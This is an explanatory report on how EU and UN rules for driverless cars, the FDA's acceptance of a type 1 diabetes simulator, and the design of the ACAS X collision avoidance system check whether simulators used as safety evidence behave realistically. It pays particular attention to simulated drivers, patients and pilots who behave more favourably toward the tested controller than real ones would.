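*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for valet parking, and left its rules on simulators unchanged.

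Under those rules, a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must document five kinds of work:

1. **Scope.** The manufacturer defines what the simulator is for, states its assumptions and limits, and lists the scenarios used to validate it.
2. **Data.** It records which data it used and how it adjusted the simulator's parameters to fit them.
3. **Verification.** It checks the code for errors, estimates numerical errors and identifies the parameters that most affect the results.
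4. **Validation.** It compares simulated and real results, using measures such as speed, time to collision or the moment when braking starts, and shows that they agree closely enough.
5. **Uncertainty.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and calculates the effect on the results. If the uncertainty is large, it must add a safety margin.

The manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios and justifies how far the simulation may differ from reality. The approval authority must assess the documents, but it can choose whether to run physical tests of the complete simulator. It may not substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on the expertise of the manufacturer's simulation team.

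*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) criticises the European rules as general and qualitative. The researchers also reviewed four other frameworks, including one from NASA, and found that such assessments rely largely on self-reporting by the model's developers. They add that small errors in several acceptable components can combine into an unacceptable error in the whole simulator. The European rules do list validation of the integrated system, but only as one of several options.

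### Would the European rules catch traffic that gives way?

The European Commission's regulation does not require manufacturers to validate the behaviour of other road users separately from the physics of the car. It lists "road user interaction" as part of the environment model, which manufacturers may validate by itself, together with the vehicle, or together with its sensors. They must use at least one of these options. The regulation defines both simulations in which traffic responds to the car and simulations that replay a recording, but does not specify when to use either.

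According to *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026), engineers typically model the tested vehicle in great detail but often use simplified models for other road users. A simulator can therefore reproduce braking distances almost perfectly while its drivers accommodate the tested car far more than real drivers would. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes matching the statistics of real traffic from reacting plausibly to the tested car's actions, and suggests that the two goals may need different measures. The European rules do not require a separate measure for reactions.

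The developers of the hypothetical simulator fitted to the cautious car could document the data, confirm the yield rate with fresh recordings and report a small uncertainty. If they then used the simulator to approve the bolder car, much of the old paperwork would still look sound. The regulation allows manufacturers to carry over documents and results from earlier assessments, and its simulator rules do not explicitly require a new validation for a new version of the driving software.

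An alert assessor could still object. The manufacturer must show that its validation data cover the functions it simulates, and the cautious car's data contain few merges into narrow gaps. The rules on uncertainty also call for comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Running the bolder car among several kinds of simulated driver, including some who never yield, could show that it relies on other drivers giving way. But the regulation leaves the manufacturer and the assessor to think of that comparison themselves.

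Physical tests can also catch the fault. Where motorway driving is relevant, the car has to join a motorway with vehicles approaching from behind at different speeds, and with a line of vehicles alongside. If those vehicles keep to a set speed, a car that relies on them to make room will fail. But the tests cover a limited number of cases, and a test driver who brakes to avoid a crash would hide the problem.

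### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle regulations voted for new rules on driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

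Members of the other treaty, including the United States, have Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The US road safety agency explains in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to start a process for bringing all or part of such a regulation into national law. It does not automatically bind manufacturers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports (2026) warned the agency that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". (A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe.)

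Both versions build on non-binding UN guidelines from 2024, which cover safety requirements, assessments and test methods. Manufacturers may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. But the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits systems that change often, but it leaves the assessor to notice when simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones.

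Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In autumn 2026 papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and the European Commission listed unfinished work on testing and credibility. A separate UN workshop in May discussed virtual testing for vehicle rules more widely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the matters the workshop's participants still had to agree on.

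### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of controllers for automated insulin delivery. These systems are used by people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The system measures glucose through a sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump. The patient's body is the controller's environment, and too much insulin can cause seizures or death.

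*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its equations model how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, how insulin spreads from the pump, and how the body responds. Each patient has different parameter values, and the simulator also models the errors of real glucose sensors and the limits of real pumps.

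The early virtual patients had the same sensitivity to insulin all day, so tests on them could make a controller that gives too much insulin at night look safe. Suppose a dose lowers a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L in the morning but by 3 mmol/L at night. A simulator that used the morning value all day would show a night-time fall from 6.5 to a safe 4.5 mmol/L, while the real patient would fall to 3.5, below the usual threshold of 3.9 for low glucose.

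Later versions removed some of these simplifications. The 2013 version, which Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) describe in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, improved the modelling of low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn.

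A controller tuned in the simulator can work in people. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010) designed one entirely in simulation and tested it on 20 adults in three countries. Compared with the patients' usual control of their pumps, it cut overnight episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5 and raised time in the target range from 64% to 78%. The tests were single stays of less than a day under medical supervision, so they provide little evidence of how well the controller would work over months of ordinary life.

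The simulator also models the body much better than behaviour. The tester sets when its simulated patients eat. A real patient who learns that the pump corrects high glucose may stop entering meals, which is a policy-induced shift. Testers can add missed entries by hand, but the equations cannot predict how often a new controller will lead to them.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models based on physics or physiology, but not those based purely on machine learning. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The evidence should be stronger the more the decision depends on the model and the worse the harm from a wrong decision. The guidance distinguishes agreement with the data used to fit a model from validation against other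 data, which would reveal if a simulator had been checked only on its calibration data.

The FDA accepted the simulator in place of animal trials, but controllers that pass in it must still go through human trials. Those trials are the main protection against a virtual patient whose responses favour the controller.

### Pilots and other aircraft in ACAS X

ACAS X is the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS II. It only gives advice, so its environment includes the pilot who receives the advice as well as the other aircraft.

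*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an algorithm that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The designers assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. The algorithm then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a table. It uses a simple model of flight in which the other aircraft changes its climb rate at random and does not move aside to help.

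The designers evaluated the table in a more detailed simulation. Its encounters came from a statistical model fitted to US radar recordings, which generates realistic combinations of height, speed, course and manoeuvre. The evaluation could therefore reveal faults in the simpler model used for design. But design and evaluation were only partly separate, because the designers used results from the encounter simulations to adjust the costs and compute new tables. Later scores in the same encounters could be somewhat too good because the tables had been tuned on them. Recorded encounters and flight tests supplied evidence from outside the model.

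The response of the pilot is the assumption most likely to flatter the system. A standard model has the pilot react after 5 seconds and change the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the system tells a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before the closest approach:

| Pilot's response | Height gained by the closest approach |
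|---|---|
| After 5 seconds | about 140 m |
| After 10 seconds | about 100 m |
| None | 0 m |

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that a system optimised for pilots who always respond as expected can become less safe when they do not. Their design model therefore includes variable pilot responses, so that the algorithm has to allow for pilots who react late or not at all.

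The danger was already known from experience with TCAS II. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed TCAS II's advice to descend, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS II's advice to climb. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. A later version of TCAS II was better at reversing its advice when one aircraft did not comply.

Outside researchers have also checked ACAS X with a theorem prover. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out when its advice is safe under stated assumptions about the pilot and the other aircraft, and found cases where the version they examined gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. Their proof did not depend on how often an encounter occurs, so it could reveal dangerous cases that the radar-based model would rarely generate.

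### How the three sectors compare

| | Driverless cars in the EU | Insulin delivery in the US | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the simulator | The manufacturer and its suppliers | University researchers, some of whom also design controllers | Largely the laboratory that designed the system, using national radar data |
| After the controller changes | Earlier simulator results may carry over | A new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New tables need new simulations and a revised industry standard |
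| After approval | Serious incidents at once, other reports within a month or yearly | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Authorities study alerts and incidents in service |

Car simulators are the least independent of the applicant, because the company seeking approval can also choose how the simulated drivers behave. A pump company that uses the accepted virtual patients can't change them, although it can tune its controller to them. The designers of ACAS X controlled both the controller and the simulation, but one logic table serves many aircraft and changes rarely, so outside experts have time to examine it. Driving software changes far more often, and each version may provoke different reactions from other drivers.

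Monitoring can make up for some of this if it records the right events. The European Commission requires a yearly report showing that a driving system performs on the road consistently with its pre-approval assessment. That comparison could reveal that real drivers yield less often than simulated ones. But if a human driver prevents a crash by braking hard, the manufacturer may have no collision to report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission presented research in October 2026 on warning signs such as short following distances, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. If manufacturers report measures like this separately for each version, they could show that a new version depends on other people's caution before that caution fails to prevent a crash.
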